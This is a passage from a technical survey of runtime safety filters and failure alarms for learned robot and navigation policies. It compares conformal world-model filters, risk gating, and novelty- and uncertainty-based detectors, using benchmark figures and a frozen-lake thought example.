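The ensemble's disagreement was still useful under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the position error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead, and planners depend on these longer predictions. The ensemble had only three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. Short training does not explain the main result, because the published model also did not account for the block's motion.

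### Using observed prediction errors

The observed latent error rose after every change in the table, which suggests using it as the warning signal. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a filter that does so. At each step, it

1. encodes the new observation and measures its distance from the latent state that the model predicted
2. adds this error to a record of earlier errors and uses them to set a radius q
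3. predicts the latent state that the next proposed action would lead to
4. searches within distance q of that prediction for the state with the lowest safety value
5. allows the action only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

Adaptive conformal inference sets q by choosing which quantile of the world model's past prediction errors to use. When the model predicts well, q is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary safety filter. Larger errors raise q, which widens the search and makes the filter more cautious. Held-out runs provide an upper limit on q, and q starts each run at this limit because the filter has no errors from that run yet.

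The guarantee concerns how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Over a run of T steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ).

Here α is the target rate, λ is the adaptation speed, and α_cal and α_traj are the tolerances that set the upper limit. In their simulated arm task, α was 0.2, α_traj 0.1, α_cal 0.05 and λ 0.05, so the bound is 0.3 + 17/T. It allows 47% of the steps in a 100-step run and exceeds 100% for runs of 24 steps or fewer. The guarantee sets no limit on accidents, and it holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter starts to intervene.

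In Cao and Bansal's navigation example, a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's ensemble score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi, a filter that adapts by comparing the value function with that function's training target, also failed to respond in time, because the same inaccurate world model produced both. The observed prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away. This example is an illustration, without a measured collision rate.

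The other tests involved manipulation. In simulation, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures. When the researchers delayed the observations or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had fewer failures, but the new filter completed the task most often. UNISafe often stalled because its score, which had been too low to help the car, was high enough to keep stopping the arm.

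In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the observations were delayed, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. All these filters still learned their margin function from labelled failures, which made up 150 of the 500 training runs in the tomato task. The search raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step.

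The filter can measure a prediction error only after the robot has acted and observed the result, so the car has to enter the slippery zone before the filter can respond. If an obstacle is predicted to be ten steps away, the car will reach it in fewer than seven, which is all the time the filter has to detect the error and turn the car. The method works when the first error is harmless and a worse one would follow, so on the lake it would help only if the ice creaked before breaking.

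Comparing predictions with observations can also miss a hazard that never appears in the observations. In the wax task, an ordinary camera image could closely match the prediction while the wax overheated.

### Estimating risk from recent history

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, do without a world model. A network receives a summary of recent observations and actions and estimates the risk ρ that each possible next action will soon cause a safety violation. An ensemble of other networks estimates the long-term reward of each action. The agent combines their highest estimate Q⁺ and lowest estimate Q⁻ into

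Q = (1 − ρ)Q⁺ + ρQ⁻.

If the estimates range from −20 to 10, an action with a 10% risk gets a value of 7 and one with a 60% risk gets −8. The agent excludes actions whose risk exceeds a fixed limit and takes the remaining action with the highest combined value. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the least risky one.

The risk network must be trained on records of whether a violation followed each action, so its training involves failures. With enough recorded falls, it could learn that each lane on the lake has a 25% risk, even though the lanes look identical. UNISafe's ensemble cannot learn this risk from safe crossings.

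Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks. In one, where an agent has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the method's average safety cost was 37, compared with 110 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without safety constraints. Its average reward was also lower, at 5.4 compared with 11.4. Some competing methods had even lower safety costs, but their average reward was below zero. In the other task, the method's safety cost was 106, compared with 278 for PPO, and its reward was 10.9, compared with 25.2.

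A third test was insulin dosing for simulated patients whose meals are hidden from the controller. The new method kept adults' blood glucose in the target range 82% of the time, compared with 74% for a planner that tracks beliefs about the hidden state, and took about a tenth of the computing time. However, it left adults with dangerously low glucose 4.2% of the time, more than twice as much as two other safety-focused methods did.

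Recent history helps most when it contains evidence of the hidden state. An unannounced meal soon shows up as rising glucose, so the controller can adjust the next dose. At the edge of the lake, the history contains no such evidence, so the risk estimate stays the same for all four lanes.

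## Failure alarms trained only on successful runs

World-model safety filters mostly learn what counts as unsafe from labelled failures. Engineers can also build an alarm from successful runs alone. They train a score for how unusual the robot's observations or planned actions are, then record it during other successful runs and set a threshold just above its usual range. Most of the evidence for such alarms comes from robot arms, with less from navigation.

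### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect for robot arms that imitate human demonstrations. They compared several scores, and the most consistent was a new one called logpZO. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns to turn data into random noise or the reverse. During training, the network receives a point partway between an observation O from a demonstration and a random noise vector Z, and learns to predict Z − O. At run time, a single step turns a new observation into an estimate of its noise:

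Ẑ = O + f(O, 0)

Here f(O, 0) is the network's prediction at the observation itself, and the score is the squared length of Ẑ. Because the training noise is independent of the observation, the ideal estimate for a familiar observation is the average of the noise, which is zero. A high score means the network has not learned to handle observations of this kind.

The score changes over the course of a normal run, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes with it. The designer sets it in four steps:

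1. Average the score at each time step over one group of successful runs. Call this μₜ.
2. For each run in a second group, find the largest excess over μₜ, measured in units of sₜ, which can be larger at times when successful runs vary more.
3. Find the value h that 95% of these largest excesses stay below.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds μₜ + h · sₜ.

Suppose the average score is 2 while the arm moves, with sₜ equal to 0.5, and 5 while it grasps an object, with sₜ equal to 1. If h is 2, the thresholds are 3 and 7, so a score of 4 would trigger the alarm during the movement but not during the grasp.

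This is a form of conformal prediction. Because the second step uses the largest excess in each run, the 5% limit on false alarms covers a whole successful run. This limit requires at least 19 runs in the second group, because a new run's largest excess has up to a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding those of n earlier runs. Some tests on a real robot used only 12 to 14 runs for this step, which can guarantee a limit of about 7% at best.

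The simulated tests included placing a square nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms. Partway through some runs, the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm. A real two-armed robot either folded a red towel or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. To cause more failures, the researchers crumpled the red towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green cleaning towel instead of a white one.

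The FAIL-Detect paper compares its method with two existing ones, PCA-kmeans and STAC. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations. STAC, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also covers, samples many plans at each step and checks whether they agree with the previous step's plans over the period that both cover.

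In simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, STAC in nine and PCA-kmeans in three. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, so a designer who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

STAC raised alarms much earlier with the changing threshold. On the square-nut task, where a successful run took 151 steps on average, its alarms came after an average of 352 steps with the original constant threshold and 119 with the changing one. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step to compute, because it sampled 256 plans each time, while logpZO took 0.04 seconds.

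On the real robot, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes triggered alarms in almost every run with a new towel or starting position, including successful runs. Setting separate thresholds for each new situation helped, but this requires successful runs in that situation. The score also uses only the two most recent observations, so it cannot accumulate evidence about a hidden state.

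### Checking the planned actions as well

A robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so FIPER, the alarm in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also checks whether the robot's plans are unusually scattered.

It scores observations with random network distillation (RND). One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the size of the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is usually larger for unfamiliar observations.

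To score actions, FIPER samples a batch of plans, divides the space of planned positions into cells, and computes the entropy of the positions over the cells. The entropy is higher when the plans are spread over more cells. Variance would be misleading because plans to pass an obstacle on the left and on the right are far apart even when both are good. FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps so one odd image does not trigger the alarm.

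The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They trained and calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real task. The table compares ways of combining the two scores. The band is the kind of threshold FAIL-Detect uses, while the step-by-step threshold treats each time step separately. The last column gives the average time of correct alarms as a share of the maximum run length.

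| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Step by step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Step by step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The researchers preferred the version in the second row. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO, whose alarms came slightly later. However, it flagged more than a third of successful runs, and its step-by-step threshold has no conformal guarantee. For each method, the researchers reported results using the window length and threshold type that worked best across the test tasks, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. They acknowledge that 78% may be too low for some uses.

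In one of the real tasks, a robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape, and part of the state was hidden. The rope bent differently depending on how it was rotated about its own axis, but the images did not show this rotation until the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back. FIPER caught all ten failures in this task, but the rotation caused only two of them. No observation-based alarm could have detected the rotation before the rope moved, though that delay does little harm when the object is a rope.

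### Alarms for general-purpose robots

A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It often receives tasks that were not in its training data, so *SAFE* (2025) argues against alarms that treat every unfamiliar task as a failure.

SAFE's own alarm trains on both successful and failed runs, using the model's internal features to predict whether the current run will fail. Only its threshold comes from successful runs alone. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. On simulated tasks that the alarm had not trained on, its better version averaged an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for logpZO and 0.66 for RND, both of which the researchers had adapted to learn from failures as well.

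Other teams estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses an ensemble. As one network turns random noise into a plan step by step, the method measures how much a second network's predicted direction differs from the first's along the same path. This requires training and storing at least two large networks.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make the variants from a single trained network. They add a small random change to some of its weight matrices:

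W′ = W + (σ / √d) · A Bᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to W, and σ sets the strength of the change. Narrow matrices require generating and storing far fewer random numbers than changing every weight independently. The original network controls the robot, while four altered copies plan from the same observation and starting noise. The score is the variance among the five plans, averaged over their steps and over the last five decisions. If the training data firmly determine what to do, small changes to the weights should hardly affect the plan.

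The researchers tested this in 6,000 simulated runs after changing the positions of objects, their appearance or the surroundings. They set all the thresholds using successful runs under the original conditions.

| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.74 | 63% |
| Entropy of sampled plans, as in FIPER | 0.84 | 71% |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.81 | 71% |
| Variance after changing the weights | 0.87 | 76% |

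RND did better on a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and now had to pick up a black one, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.86. That test had only 50 runs.

The method needs no training, but it still uses some failure data, because the researchers chose σ by how well the score separated failed runs from successful ones. The best σ was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing.

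Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, avoid running several networks. They compare the model's internal features for the current observation with those for its training demonstrations, using the variance of a Gaussian process. With a single demonstration, the score would be

u = 1 − k² / (1 + λ),

where k is the similarity between the two observations, from 0 to 1, and λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.001, the score is 1 for a completely different observation, 0.75 for a similarity of one half and 0.001 for an identical observation. The method ranked tasks by their failure rate about as well as an ensemble of two networks, and one version computed its score up to about 50 times faster. But Keller and colleagues found that the usual test mainly rewards recognising which tasks the demonstrations cover. It is much weaker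 evidence that a score can predict which attempts at the same task will fail.

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) proposes another low-compute score, called accel, for models that generate plans by flow matching. Accel identified failing runs well before they ended, without extra training or repeated sampling.

### Progress towards a goal

In navigation, an alarm can also check whether the agent is getting closer to its goal. Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GroundControl*, used this idea with agents that follow written instructions to find an object. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, estimates the agent's distance from the goal and how fast it is changing. At each step, it predicts the next distance and computes

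(observed distance − predicted distance)² / predicted variance.

If the filter predicts 3 m with a variance of 0.04 and the agent is 3.4 m away, the result is 0.16 / 0.04 = 4, a fairly large surprise. GroundControl adds terms for the filter's own uncertainty and the agent's uncertainty about its action, then takes the highest value in the run and converts it to a number K between 0 and 1. The score for the run is

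U = 0.30 K + 0.25 P + 0.20 M + 0.15 D + 0.10 R.

P is the share of the original distance left at the end, M is the share of steps that brought the agent no closer, D measures detours, and R is the share of steps that reversed the previous one.

The researchers tested how well the scores ranked 300 runs from the EB-Navigation benchmark. They sorted the runs from lowest score to highest and, for each possible cut-off, calculated the failure rate among the runs scoring below it. They then averaged these rates and subtracted the lowest average that any ordering could achieve, so a perfect ranking gets zero. With OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o as the agent, GroundControl's result was 0.0024, compared with 0.19 for the entropy of the agent's actions and 0.28 for random scores.

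This result does not show that GroundControl can anticipate failures. Darabi and colleagues calculated U after each run had ended, and they counted a run as a success if the agent finished within 1 m of the target. The term P measures nearly the same thing. For an agent that starts 5 m away, P is 0.18 if it finishes at 0.9 m, which is a success, and 0.8 if it finishes at 4 m. They also propose a running score that would start a recovery manoeuvre at 0.35 and stop the agent at 0.65, but they did not test it. The agent would also need to know its true distance from the goal, which it often does not know when searching for an object.

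### Weak ice and harmless novelty

On the lake, the learner's view is the same wherever the weak ice is, and its demonstrations include many safe crossings of every lane. The logpZO, RND and Gaussian-process scores are therefore all low at the edge of the ice. The learner's plans are spread over five routes, but they are just as spread out in successful runs, so FIPER's threshold allows for this spread. Plans from networks with different weights may disagree, but by the same amount on every lake.

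SAFE has an advantage because it learns from failures. Like the risk network of Liu and colleagues, one version could learn the risk of each route from enough recorded falls, provided the model's internal features reflect the route it is about to take. But the threshold would still prevent most of the alarms. Until the ice creaks or breaks, safe and unsafe crossings look the same, so any alarm flags the same share f of both. If the learner takes the five routes equally often, safe crossings make up three quarters of its successful episodes, so a 5% limit on false alarms requires

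0.75 · f ≤ 0.05, or f ≤ 0.067.

An alarm that meets this limit can catch at most about one unsafe crossing in 15 before the ice shows any sign of breaking, no matter how good its score is. The pair model doesn't have this restriction because its limit applies to the risk of each route instead.

If the ice cracks visibly before it gives way, logpZO could raise an alarm as soon as the crack changes the view. FIPER would take longer because it adds up observation scores over a window of recent decisions. Suppose each decision normally scores 1, the window covers 25 decisions and the threshold is 30. If cracked ice scores 3, the total rises from 25 to 27, 29 and then 31, crossing the threshold at the third decision. Even then, FIPER raises an alarm only once the planned actions are also unusually scattered. SAFE might respond to the crack if the failures it was trained on began the same way.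 GroundControl would respond only once the agent stopped getting closer to the goal, probably after it had fallen in.

GroundControl could even favour the dangerous route. In the 5 × 5 version of Frozen Lake, a straight crossing brings the agent closer to the goal at every step, while the safe route round the lake starts with two steps that take it further away. Together, the terms M and D add about 0.09 to the safe route's score and nothing to the crossing's.

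Novelty scores are more useful when a hazard coincides with unusual observations. If a thaw leaves puddles on the ice and the demonstrations contain none, logpZO and RND could raise an alarm before the agent sets out. They could also raise one if someone left a red sled on the shore, although the sled makes no route more dangerous. FIPER would not raise an alarm over the sled unless it made the planned actions more scattered, and the perturbation score would stay low as long as the altered networks still output similar actions.

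Lee and Har's results support this distinction. In one set of tests, they changed the colour, texture or size of objects, and the robot still succeeded in 94% of runs. RND's balanced accuracy was 52%, close to guessing, compared with 89% for the perturbation score.
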